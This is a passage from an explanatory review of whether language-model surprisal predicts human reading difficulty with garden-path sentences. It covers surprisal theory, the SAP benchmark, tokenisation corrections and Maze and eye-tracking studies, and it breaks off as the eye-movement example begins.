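# Do language model surprisal and internal states predict human difficulty with garden-path sentences?

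## What is a garden-path sentence, and why should word predictability explain its difficulty?

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose beginning favours an analysis that a later word rules out. The best-known English example, published by the psychologist Thomas Bever in 1970, is "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most readers take *raced* as the main verb, expect the sentence to end at *barn*, and then cannot fit *fell* into the sentence. The sentence actually means that the horse which someone raced past the barn fell. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone down the garden path", meaning to mislead them.

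Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have worked with these sentences for half a century because readers' mistakes reveal how they process language, which is hard to observe when reading goes smoothly. They disagree about why *fell* takes so long to read. Some think readers have built the wrong structure and need time to repair it. Surprisal theory instead holds that *fell* is slow because it is very unlikely at that point, and unlikely words are slow to read everywhere, so no separate repair is involved. Language models compute how likely each word is, so researchers can now use surprisal theory to predict reading times in milliseconds and compare the predictions with people's actual reading times.

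### Three standard garden paths

The largest collection of such reading times is the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) benchmark, which Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) gathered from 2,000 people in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. It has 24 matched sets of garden-path sentences, and one of these sets shows the three types that researchers use most.

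| Type | Ambiguous sentence | Unambiguous control | What readers first assume | What the sentence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm… | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm… | The girl gave the lamb food | Someone served lamb to the girl, and she stayed calm |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm… | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm… | The girl came across the lamb | The girl learned that the lamb stayed calm |
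| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm… | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm… | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |

Each label abbreviates two possible readings. In MV/RR, *fed* is either the main verb or the verb of a reduced relative clause, which is a relative clause without its "who was". In NP/S, *found* takes either a noun phrase as its object or an embedded sentence. In NP/Z, *attacked* takes either a noun phrase or nothing ("zero").

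In each ambiguous sentence, *remained* is the disambiguating word, which rules out the preferred analysis. *Relatively* and *calm* are the spillover words, where delayed slowing often shows up. The garden-path effect is how much longer people spend on these words in the ambiguous sentence than in the control. Since the words are identical in both, their length and rarity cannot explain the difference. Huang and colleagues also had people rate the unambiguous versions for plausibility, and revised them until every condition averaged above 5 on a 7-point scale, so an odd final meaning is unlikely to explain it either.

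NP/Z sentences generally slow people more than NP/S sentences do, although in both *the lamb* looks like an object at first and turns out to be a subject. A theory of garden paths has to explain this difference as well as the slowing.

The benchmark also compares object relative clauses, where the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb ("the bus driver that the kids followed"), with subject relative clauses, where it is the subject ("the bus driver that followed the kids"). English readers generally find object relatives harder, and some researchers attribute part of that difficulty to memory load.

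### How researchers measure reading difficulty

Most of the evidence comes from self-paced reading. A row of dashes hides the sentence, and each key press reveals the next word and covers the last one. The computer records the time between presses. In the SAP experiment, each person read 92 sentences this way in about 25 minutes and answered a comprehension question after every one. Forty of the sentences were fillers, ordinary text without difficult syntax. Fillers keep people from noticing what the experiment is about, and here they also let researchers estimate how many milliseconds an unlikely word adds to reading time when no garden path is involved. The method is cheap and works online, but readers can't look back at earlier words. They can also press the key before they have finished processing a word, so the two spillover words matter because the delay may show up there.

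In eye-tracking studies, readers can look back at earlier words. A camera or similar device follows their eyes as they rest on a word for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another. Researchers can then separate the first reading of a passage from later rereading and see where backward eye movements land.

In the Maze task, the reader sees two words at a time and must choose the one that can continue the sentence. Researchers measure how long a correct choice takes. Readers can hardly choose until they have fitted the new word into the sentence, so difficulty tends to appear on the word that causes it, with less spillover onto later words. However, the task is a rather unnatural way of reading.

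### Difficulty as repair

Frazier and Rayner (1982) gave the classic statement of the repair view in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*. They proposed that people build one parse (a grammatical structure for the words read so far) at a time, following two rules. Under *late closure*, the reader attaches new words to the phrase already under construction, if the grammar permits. Under *minimal attachment*, the reader builds the structure with the fewest nodes, which are the points in the sentence's tree diagram. Late closure makes *the lamb* the object of *attacked*. Minimal attachment makes it the object of *found*, since opening an embedded sentence would add a node, and favours the main-verb reading of *fed* for a similar reason. When *remained* does not fit the parse, the reader must give it up and build another, a step called reanalysis, which takes time.

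Their experiment tracked the eye movements of sixteen students as they read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him", along with versions in which the reader's first interpretation turns out right ("…a mile this seems…"). Sentences that violated late closure took 62.5 milliseconds per letter to read, compared with 52.5 for those consistent with it. Reading slowed as soon as the students reached the disambiguating words. In the harder versions with a long ambiguous phrase ("a mile and a half"), the last fixation before those words averaged 236 milliseconds and the first fixation on them averaged 301.

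Frazier and Rayner also asked how readers repair their mistake. Readers might start the sentence again, work backward step by step from the point of failure, or use the nature of the failure to work out where the mistake lies and go straight there, which Frazier and Rayner called selective reanalysis. About half of the backward eye movements ended in the ambiguous phrase, and about a third of all backward movements jumped there directly from the disambiguating words. Readers seldom returned to the start unless they had already reached the end. These results favour selective reanalysis as the usual routine, but three of the sixteen students often continued to the end of the sentence, visibly confused, and then reread it all.

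Under selective reanalysis, some garden-path sentences can be harder than others because their errors are harder to repair, whatever the probability of the words. In an NP/S sentence, the verb that lacks a subject comes right after a suitable noun phrase, so the error is easy to find. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", no noun phrase is free to be the subject of *fell*, and everything before it already makes sense. The reader has no clue that the mistake happened at *raced*.

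Frazier and Rayner also used this experiment to argue against the idea that people hold several parses in mind at once. Doing so should take extra effort while the ambiguity lasts, but the students read the ambiguous phrase no more slowly than the words before it. This is evidence against the idea that readers give every parse equal attention, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they rank the parses. Frazier and Rayner granted that a parallel theory could fit their data if rejecting one parse took longer than rejecting the other. They objected that such a theory would not predict which parse was harder to reject until someone specified it in more detail.

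### Difficulty as surprise

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) made this idea concrete with a language model. A language model takes a sequence of words and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The simplest kind looks up counts of short word sequences. Hale's kind uses a grammar in which each rule has a probability. Today's language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, without anyone labelling the grammar.

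From the probability comes surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | words so far)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of about ten bits.

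Hale's program tracks all possible parses of a sentence and adds up their probabilities. Each new word eliminates the parses it does not fit, so the total shrinks, and the word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the old total to the new one. On this account, difficulty is the work of discarding parses, and "reanalysis plays no role". Using a toy grammar with probabilities estimated from 500 parsed sentences, the program gave *fell* 5.9 bits in the sentence about the horse, while no earlier word exceeded one bit. Hale then compared "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" with a control containing "who was", and *resigned* had a surprisal of 6.7 bits in the first and 5.9 in the control. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Hale left open whether such values would match the times in any particular experiment. The same method gave object relatives a higher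 surprisal than subject relatives, 4.5 bits against 0.2 at the word that reveals the clause type, because subject relatives made up 87% of the relative clauses Hale counted.

### Why surprisal measures a change of mind

Hale's argument relied on a particular kind of grammar. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a more general starting point. Suppose a reader has some degree of belief in every complete structure T the sentence might turn out to have, where T consists of all the sentence's words and their analysis. Each new word changes those beliefs, and Levy proposes that the word's difficulty is the size of the change.

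The standard measure of such a change is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each structure, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these using the new probabilities as weights:

change = Σ P_new(T) × log₂ [ P_new(T) / P_old(T) ]

Before the new word arrives, the probability of any structure that fits the words so far is its overall probability divided by the total for all structures that fit:

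P_old(T) = P(T) / P(words so far)

After the word arrives, the structures that clash with it drop to zero. For every survivor the top of the fraction is the same as before and only the total at the bottom has shrunk:

P_new(T) = P(T) / P(words so far + new word)

Dividing the second by the first cancels P(T), which leaves

P_new(T) / P_old(T) = P(words so far) / P(words so far + new word) = 1 / P(new word | words so far)

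The ratio no longer depends on T. All the surviving structures grow by the same factor, so the logarithm comes out of the sum, the remaining probabilities add up to one, and

change = −log₂ P(new word | words so far)

which is the word's surprisal. The proof needs very little. It holds for any grammar and any set of structures, provided that nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations at the same moment.

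A small example shows what this means for a garden path. Suppose a reader has got as far as "The girl fed the lamb" and gives the main-verb parse a probability of 0.95 and the reduced relative 0.05. The next word is *remained*. Say it has probability 0.0001 under the main-verb parse, where it hardly fits, and 0.1 under the reduced relative, where a verb is due. Its overall probability is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051

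or 7.6 bits of surprisal. In the control, "who was" has already removed the main-verb parse, so the probability of *remained* is simply 0.1, or 3.3 bits. The predicted garden-path effect is the gap of 4.3 bits. Meanwhile the reader's belief in the reduced relative has leapt from 5% to 98%. There was no separate repair step; the whole revision happened in the updating.

Of the 7.6 bits in the example, 4.1 come from the change in beliefs about the two parses. The other 3.5 come from learning which word came next out of the many that each parse allowed, and they belong in the sum because Levy's complete structures include the words. The gap of 4.3 bits between the two sentences is close to its maximum. Even if *remained* were impossible under the main-verb parse, its probability could not fall below 0.05 × 0.1, so the gap could not exceed log₂(1/0.05), which is 4.3 bits to one decimal place.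 As long as the word is equally likely under the correct parse in both sentences, the predicted effect depends almost entirely on how little belief the reader had left in that parse.

### The price of a bit

Levy's identity is a mathematical result that nobody disputes. To apply it to reading times, Levy openly assumes that difficulty is proportional to the size of the update. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, give one possible reason for this assumption. If the brain stores probabilities as levels of activation, a larger change of belief means a larger physical change, which plausibly takes more work.

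If the slowdown is proportional to surprisal, each extra bit should add the same number of milliseconds. Halving a word's probability adds one bit, so it should slow reading equally whether the word was likely or unlikely, and whether it appears in a garden-path sentence or a newspaper story. In self-paced reading, each bit adds about 4 milliseconds, according to Smith and Levy (2013) in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*. At that rate, the 4.3 bits in the example would slow reading by about 17 milliseconds.

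Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, worked backward from a measured slowdown to the surprisal needed to explain it. An earlier laboratory study had found a garden-path effect of 70 milliseconds for NP/Z sentences. At 4 milliseconds per bit, that effect requires a surprisal difference of 17.5 bits, so the disambiguating word must be about 185,000 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in its control. By the reasoning about the ceiling, readers would have to give the correct parse odds of roughly 1 in 185,000 just before reaching that word. Ordinary language models produce a far smaller gap. According to a summary by Yoshida and colleagues, their surprisal accounts for only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown on the SAP benchmark.

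In surprisal theory, grammar, meaning and context can affect reading difficulty only by changing the probability of the next word, so Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". Two models that assign the same probabilities to words must therefore predict the same difficulty, however different their inner workings. This is why researchers can use neural language models to test a theory about parsing, even though the models contain no explicit parser. The theory also rules out the repair theorist's explanation that some garden-path sentences are harder because their repair is more awkward. If NP/Z sentences are harder than NP/S sentences, the probability of *remained* must drop more between the control and ambiguous versions in NP/Z.

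Van Schijndel and Linzen call theories of this kind single-stage accounts because they explain garden-path difficulty with one process, the updating of probabilities. Their appeal is simplicity. If readers are sensitive to word probability anyway, and that sensitivity produces garden-path effects of the right size, there is no need to propose a special repair mechanism.

### The case from ordinary text

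Readers slow down on less predictable words. Smith and Levy found in two large datasets that reading time rises with the logarithm of a word's improbability, and the relation held from very predictable words to words about a million times less likely.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the logarithmic relation against the idea that readers prepare for words they expect and save time when they guess right. If that idea is correct, reading time should track raw probability, and the difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 should hardly matter because readers wouldn't prepare for either word. Under surprisal theory, that difference is 3.3 bits and should affect reading time as much as the difference between 1 and 0.1. The team used six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points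 from self-paced reading, eye tracking and the Maze task, and estimated word probabilities with five language models. On data not used for fitting, surprisal predicted reading times better than raw probability did. A straight-line relation to surprisal also did better overall than curves that bent up or down, although the margins over the gentler curves were slim and the best curve varied somewhat between datasets and models.

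In their results, better language models did not always predict human reading times better. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted them better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

The main experimental evidence against a logarithmic effect has weakened. In 2021 Brothers and Kuperberg reported a linear effect of raw probability, using carefully constructed sentences and people's guesses of the next word. Shain and colleagues reanalysed those data with GPT-2 probabilities and again found a logarithmic effect. The entry on *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2021 result, a 2026 eye-movement study by Buggy and colleagues, which also found a logarithmic effect. Wilcox and colleagues reported in 2023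 that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, so the pattern is not limited to English.

Reading time seems to rise by a steady amount per bit of surprisal in ordinary prose, which is the strongest reason to expect the same in garden-path sentences. But ordinary prose contains very few garden paths. Huang and colleagues point out that even when a corpus includes some, easy sentences outnumber them so heavily that a model could mispredict the difficulty of every garden path with almost no effect on its overall fit. Shain and colleagues claim that surprisal is an important cause of reading difficulty but not the only one, and they name garden-path constructions among the cases where experiments have found an influence beyond surprisal.

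## Does surprisal predict how much readers slow down?

Surprisal correctly predicts the direction of the effect. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) tested four neural models with the kind of experiment psychologists run on people, using surprisal at the disambiguating word in place of reading time. Three were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They were trained on roughly 800 million, 90 million and one million words of English. The fourth was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds an explicit parse as it predicts each word. It was trained on about a million words of text with the parses marked.

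All four models gave the disambiguating word a higher surprisal in garden-path sentences than in the controls. In MV/RR sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", the gap was 3.6 bits in the 90-million-word LSTM, 2.8 in the RNNG, 1.9 in the largest LSTM and only 0.3 in the smallest. In NP/Z sentences, the two larger LSTMs showed a smaller garden-path effect when the verb could not take an object, as in "When the dog struggled the vet…".

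The models already differed from people in some ways. Readers generally find a garden path harder the longer the wrong analysis has lasted, but in two of the four models the garden-path effect shrank as the ambiguous stretch got longer. Three of the models also showed a significant effect after *given*, as in "The woman given the sandwich…", although *given* cannot be a main verb there.

### From bits to milliseconds

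A gap of two or three bits is a success if the question is whether surprisal rises at the right word. Van Schijndel and Linzen asked whether it rises enough, using a method that most later work has followed:

1. Compute the surprisal of each word in the filler sentences.
2. Fit a statistical model (a regression) that predicts the reading time of each filler word from its own surprisal and that of the three words before it, while controlling for word length, frequency and position. The weights on surprisal give the cost of a bit in milliseconds.
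3. Compute surprisal for the garden-path sentences and their controls, and multiply it by those weights.
4. Subtract the prediction for the control from the prediction for the garden-path sentence, and compare the difference with the slowdown in people.

The regression includes the three earlier words because of spillover. With the main model, each bit of surprisal added 1.10 milliseconds to the next word, 0.37 to the word after that and 0.39 to the third. It had no reliable effect on the reading time of the surprising word itself. If S(i) is the surprisal of word i, the time that surprisal adds to word i is

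1.10 × S(i−1) + 0.37 × S(i−2) + 0.39 × S(i−3)

so one bit costs just under 2 milliseconds in total. That is about half the rate that Smith and Levy found.

The main model was an LSTM trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. Wikipedia sentences average 27 words, and van Schijndel and Linzen worried that a model trained on them might underestimate the difficulty of complicated syntax. So they trained a second LSTM on soap opera dialogue, whose sentences average nine words.

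The reading times came from two online experiments by Prasad and Linzen. In one, 224 people read NP/S and NP/Z sentences, with average garden-path effects of 15 and 28 milliseconds. In the other, 73 people read MV/RR sentences, with an average effect of 22 milliseconds. These effects are small compared with the 70 milliseconds from the earlier laboratory study of NP/Z sentences, so they should have been easier to predict from surprisal. Even so, at 2 milliseconds per bit, predicting the NP/Z effect would take a surprisal difference of about 14 bits.

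Both models predicted a slowdown in all three constructions, but it was significantly too small in each. The shortfall was smallest for NP/S and largest for NP/Z. The models also predicted slightly more difficulty for NP/S than for NP/Z, the reverse of the human pattern. The soap opera model did no better than the Wikipedia model, so overly literary training data does not explain the shortfall.

Surprisal did better on the timing of the slowdown, at least in two constructions. In MV/RR sentences, the models predicted no appreciable slowdown on the disambiguating word and a clear one on the next word, and readers showed the same pattern. The Wikipedia model also roughly matched the pattern across words in NP/S sentences. For NP/Z, both models wrongly predicted that people would read the disambiguating word faster in the garden-path sentence than in the control. The formula gives a word's own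 surprisal no weight, so that prediction depends entirely on differences in the words before it.

Van Schijndel and Linzen checked whether the models never assign very low probabilities, and whether they miss the ambiguity. The models quite regularly gave filler words more than 18 bits of surprisal, which is about what the disambiguating word would need to predict readers' slowdown. To check for the ambiguity, van Schijndel and Linzen grouped the Wikipedia model's next-word predictions by part of speech. In the controls, the model gave a high probability to a verb, which is correct. In the garden-path sentences, it favoured continuations that fit the wrong parse, such as a prepositional phrase or a punctuation mark. The model's probabilities tracked the ambiguity, but the resulting rise in surprisal was too small.

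They also tried replacing surprisal with entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next word, and with the drop in entropy from one word to the next. Both did worse than surprisal, and in most cases they predicted no garden-path effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

### The test with 2,000 readers

Van Schijndel and Linzen tested 73 readers in one experiment and 224 in the other, too few to establish which construction was hardest for people. Huang and colleagues built the SAP benchmark partly to settle this question. Its sentences are matched across the three garden-path constructions, and the same people read all three. Each participant saw only four sentences per condition, because readers get used to a strange construction after seeing it repeatedly. The 2,000 participants still provided 8,000 observations per condition, with 220 to 440 readers for each sentence.

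They took surprisal from two models, the same Wikipedia LSTM and the smallest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. The smallest version has 117 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text.

For most contrasts, readers slowed down most on the first spillover word. The table gives the effect on that word, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Huang and colleagues also split the readers into two random halves and compared how the individual sentences differed from one another in each half. The last column shows how closely the halves agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

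| Contrast | Slowdown on first spillover word | 95% range | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 202 ms | 179 to 224 | 0.81 |
| NP/Z | 150 ms | 117 to 184 | 0.82 |
| NP/S | 64 ms | 34 to 92 | 0.84 |
| Agreement error | 57 ms | 45 to 70 | 0.45 |
| High attachment | 27 ms | 16 to 36 | 0.44 |

People clearly had the most difficulty with MV/RR sentences, followed by NP/Z and then NP/S. The effects are much larger than in the earlier online data. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because their participants had little chance to get used to each construction.

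At the same word, the LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 milliseconds for MV/RR sentences and GPT-2 predicted 7.1, but readers slowed down by 202. For NP/S sentences, the observed slowdown was about ten times the predicted one.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, work through the MV/RR case in round numbers for the disambiguating word and both spillover words together. Over these words, GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the garden-path sentence than in the control. Each bit costs about 2 milliseconds on the fillers, so the prediction is

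4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

People took more than 300 milliseconds longer, nearly 40 times the predicted slowdown. The rate of 2 milliseconds per bit is a simplification. In Huang and colleagues' regression, each bit of GPT-2 surprisal adds about 1.1 milliseconds on the word itself, 1.1 on the next word and 0.6 on the one after, or 2.8 in all. Using that total raises the prediction to about 11 milliseconds, still less than 4% of the observed slowdown.

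At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds requires a surprisal difference of 150 bits, so the disambiguating word would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control. Even at Smith and Levy's higher estimate of 4 milliseconds per bit, it would have to be about 10²² times less probable. Nobody could learn such odds from experience, so a reader could reach them only by discarding the correct parse almost completely.

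The models also failed to reproduce the order of difficulty. Their predicted effects for the three garden paths were so similar that the uncertainty ranges all overlapped. This is arguably a bigger problem for surprisal theory than underestimating the size of the effects, because changing the assumed slowdown per bit of surprisal cannot fix it. If we raised that slowdown about thirtyfold to match the MV/RR effect, the predicted effect for NP/S would be roughly 190 milliseconds, three times what readers showed.

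One possible explanation is that the models give too much weight to which particular word comes next and too little to its grammatical role. When Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) rebalanced the two in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, the predictions came only somewhat closer to how much readers slowed down.

### Differences between individual sentences

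Surprisal could predict the wrong size for garden-path effects and still predict which sentences are harder than others. The SAP benchmark has enough readers per sentence to check this, and the sentences differ a lot. The easiest NP/Z sentence slowed people by 59 milliseconds and the hardest by 258. About a third of the NP/S sentences showed no reliable effect, while every MV/RR sentence showed one, mostly around 200 milliseconds.

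For each construction, Huang and colleagues correlated the predicted effect for each sentence with the observed effect. Noise in the data limits how well any prediction can match it, so they used the agreement between two halves of the readers as the ceiling. Surprisal did best on NP/S, where it accounted for slightly over half of the explainable variation. It accounted for less than half in MV/RR and NP/Z, and for very little in the high-attachment and agreement sentences. The models' predictions varied from sentence to sentence about as much as the human effects did, so the poor match isn't due to too little variation in the predictions.

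The older explanations did not fully account for these differences either. Huang and colleagues tested how often each verb takes the structure in question and how plausible the wrong reading is (for example, that a girl fed a lamb). Much of the variation remains unexplained by either approach, even though it is consistent across readers and therefore real.

### Attachment ambiguities and agreement errors

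The benchmark includes two other kinds of difficult sentence that help to show where the shortfall comes from.

In attachment ambiguities, a relative clause could describe either of two nouns. In "Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who decides almost everything", either person could be the one deciding. Making one noun plural removes the ambiguity. In "the executive of the assistants who decides", the clause must describe the executive, the more distant noun, which is called high attachment. In "the executives of the assistant who decides", it must describe the assistant, which is called low attachment.

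Surprisal theory predicts that the ambiguous version is the easiest. The word *decides* fits both parses there, so its probability is the sum of contributions from both, while in the other versions only one parse contributes. Some earlier experiments found this advantage. Huang and colleagues found that high attachment slowed readers by 27 milliseconds compared with the ambiguous version, about five times the predicted amount, and that low attachment did not detectably slow them. They take this as support for the repair view, since a reader who always attaches the clause to the nearest noun has to revise only when that turns out wrong.

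The missing slowdown for low attachment is weaker evidence against surprisal theory than it appears. Suppose a reader gives low attachment a probability of 0.95 before reaching *decides*. If the verb is equally likely under either parse, ruling out high attachment adds log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, of surprisal, which is too little for a reading experiment to detect. Ruling out low attachment adds log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. Surprisal theory therefore predicts that a reader who strongly prefers low attachment will slow down measurably only when the sentence requires high attachment. Huang and colleagues also suggest that earlier results differed because the advantage for ambiguous sentences may appear only when the task lets people read shallowly and leave the ambiguity unresolved. Their own participants had to answer a comprehension question after every sentence.

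Sentences with agreement errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately", slowed readers by 57 milliseconds. This is about seven times the slowdown predicted from surprisal, a smaller factor than in MV/RR. The result is evidence against attributing the whole shortfall to reanalysis, because these sentences have no correct parse to recover.

Agreement errors are also hard for surprisal theory to explain. They should be very improbable, yet they slowed readers much less than the MV/RR and NP/Z sentences, which are grammatical. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may blame the error on a typo or their own faulty memory and keep reading. Doing so helps less in a garden-path sentence, where the reader still has to work out what it means.

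The comparison of object and subject relative clauses was inconclusive. Readers slowed at the verb of the object relative ("that the kids followed"). This fits memory-based theories better than surprisal theory, because surprisal should peak earlier, at *the*. But the words before the comparison point necessarily differ between the two clause types, and spillover from them may have hidden an earlier effect.

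### Is the filler rate a fair test?

The comparison assumes that each bit of surprisal slows readers by the same amount in easy sentences and garden-path sentences. Defenders of surprisal could argue for a higher rate in garden-path sentences, but they would give up the single rate that makes the theory attractive. Huang and colleagues point out that fitting a separate rate to each construction would trivially produce a good match.

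A better objection is that the fillers may give a poor estimate of the rate. In the SAP data, a regression that used only length, frequency and position predicted the filler reading times about as well as one that included surprisal, so easy sentences are not ideal for measuring surprisal's effect. But the error would have to be very large. For 4 bits to produce a 300-millisecond slowdown, each bit would have to add 75 milliseconds. An ordinary filler word with a surprisal of 10 bits would then take 750 milliseconds longer than a fully predictable word, when people usually spend only about 400 milliseconds on a word. Van Schijndel and Linzen doubled their rate in an early analysis, and the predictions were still far too small.

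The statistical analysis could also exaggerate the human effects, because very slow responses can inflate average reading times. Researchers often reduce the influence of these responses by taking logarithms of the times. When Huang and colleagues did this, their estimates of the human effects fell by almost half but were still 3 to 27 times the predicted effects, compared with 5 to 31 times in the main analysis. They prefer the untransformed times because, with logarithms, each extra bit of surprisal would multiply the reading time instead of adding a fixed amount.

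### How splitting words into tokens affects the numbers

GPT-2 predicts tokens, which are common strings of characters, either whole words or fragments of words. To get the probability of a word, researchers usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) showed that this calculation contains an error. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the space between two words is part of the second word's first token. A word's probability therefore includes the space before it but not the space after it, which leaves out the probability that the word ends there.

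Suppose a sentence begins "I was a" and the model gives the token *mat* a probability of 0.01. It then gives *ron* a probability of 0.9 after *mat*, because *matron* is much more likely here than *mat*. The usual method assigns 0.01 to the word *mat* and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to *matron*. These add up to 0.019, although only 0.01 was available for all words starting with *mat*. The probabilities of all words in the vocabulary can therefore sum to more than one. The method also assigns some of the surprisal to the wrong word. The word is unlikely to end at *mat*, but this affects only the probability of the token that follows, so the next word gets the extra surprisal.

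The correction moves the probability of each space back to the word that it ends:

corrected P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts before it)

If a new word was certain to start after "I was a", the probability of *mat* is now 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Its surprisal rises from 6.6 bits to 10, and the probabilities of *mat* and *matron* add up to 0.01, as they should.

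This matters for NP/Z sentences because, when *turned* is the disambiguating word and follows *left the room*, GPT-2 gives a very high probability to a comma after *room*. The usual method adds the surprisal of the missing comma to *turned*, but people doing self-paced reading can already see that there is no comma when they read *room*. When Oh and Schuler applied the correction to the SAP sentences with several sizes of GPT-2, the predicted garden-path effect on the spillover words shrank, significantly so in nearly every comparison. The predicted effect on the disambiguating word did not change, because spillover from the extra surprisal on *room* made up the difference. Surprisal therefore underpredicts the slowdown in NP/Z sentences by somewhat more than Huang and colleagues reported.

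Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently found the same error and identified it in many recent studies. When they repeated two earlier analyses with the corrected probabilities, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions stayed the same. The correction's effect on ordinary text is less settled. Oh and Schuler found that it made surprisal a poorer predictor of reading times in two collections of such text, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same two. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the teams used different control variables in their regressions.

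Splitting words into tokens cannot be the main reason surprisal underestimates how much readers slow down, because the Wikipedia LSTM predicts whole words and underestimates the slowdown about as badly as GPT-2 does.

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (July 2026) objects more broadly that surprisal theory does not specify whether readers predict characters, fragments or words, so researchers who add word boundaries to the calculation are making their own assumption. That is a fair criticism of how loosely the theory connects to any particular model, but it does not suggest a way to close the thirtyfold gap.

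### The same shortfall in the Maze task

The Maze task is a useful check because it has less spillover. Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) used a version of it in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, with 30 people per item. Participants in a Maze task usually choose between a word that fits the sentence and one that doesn't. In ungrammatical sentences neither word would fit, so at the crucial words participants chose between a real word and a made-up one.

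The study tested sixteen constructions with GPT-2, an RNNG and two LSTMs. The only garden path was the main-verb/reduced-relative ambiguity (MV/RR), and nearly all the other constructions compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Surprisal was higher in the version expected to be harder about as often as human reading times were longer there. But on average across the sixteen constructions, the predicted slowdown was smaller than the human one by 95 milliseconds for GPT-2, 107 for the RNNG, and 117 and 126 for the two LSTMs. MV/RR was among the constructions that surprisal predicted worst.

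The estimated slowdown per bit of surprisal was higher in this study, at 12 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 19 for the RNNG. Wilcox and colleagues calculated that the slowdown per bit would have to be multiplied by 4 for GPT-2, 11 for the RNNG and 23 for one of the LSTMs for the predictions to fall within the human range in 90% of tests. The factor of 4 is much smaller than the factor of about 30 for MV/RR in the SAP data, but most of the sentences in this study contained errors rather than garden paths, and the shortfall for errors was smaller in the SAP data too. Wilcox and colleagues also included the difficult words when they estimated the slowdown per bit, which should favour the models.

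In self-paced reading, the effect of surprisal may level off for very surprising words. In the Maze task, however, Boyce and Levy found in 2020 that response times keep rising linearly with surprisal even beyond 20 bits. Wilcox and colleagues therefore doubt that such levelling off explains why surprisal predicted less slowing than they observed.

All of these experiments used English. Surprisal succeeds with ordinary text in eleven languages, but we can't infer from this how large the garden-path shortfall is in the other ten. The size of the tokenisation error may also vary between languages, particularly in those written without spaces between words.

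In self-paced reading and the Maze, repair can appear only as a delay before the next key press. In an eye-tracking study with 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates, Timkey et al. (2026) found that surprisal approximates the early slowdown well but does not explain the increase in rereading.

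## Which parts of eye movements does surprisal predict, and which does it miss?

Self-paced reading gives a single delay before each key press, which could include the time a reader takes to recognise an unexpected word, notice that their first parse was wrong and find another. Readers who can see the whole sentence can also go back and reread it. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) used readers' eye movements to work out which part of the difficulty surprisal fails to predict.

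They tracked the eyes of 424 native English speakers at four American universities. They excluded 21 people who answered too many questions about the fillers wrong and 35 who blinked too often at the crucial words, which left 368. Each person read 52 test sentences from the SAP benchmark, four from each of 13 conditions, mixed with 40 fillers from news articles, magazines and fiction. Each sentence appeared in full on one line, and the tracker recorded the position of the right eye 1,000 times a second.

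Earlier tests had used only a few language models, whose probabilities might not have matched people's expectations. Timkey and colleagues therefore used 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Of these, 152 came from Pythia, a series of transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because the team also used copies saved at 19 points during training. The rest came from four sizes of GPT-2, LSTMs, RNNGs, Mamba (a newer type of network that also keeps a running memory), and two models that randomly drop some of the earlier words.

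### Four measures from one reading

Take the NP/S sentence "The suspect showed the file deserved further investigation", where *deserved* is the disambiguating word. Suppose a reader's eyes move like this, with invented durations:

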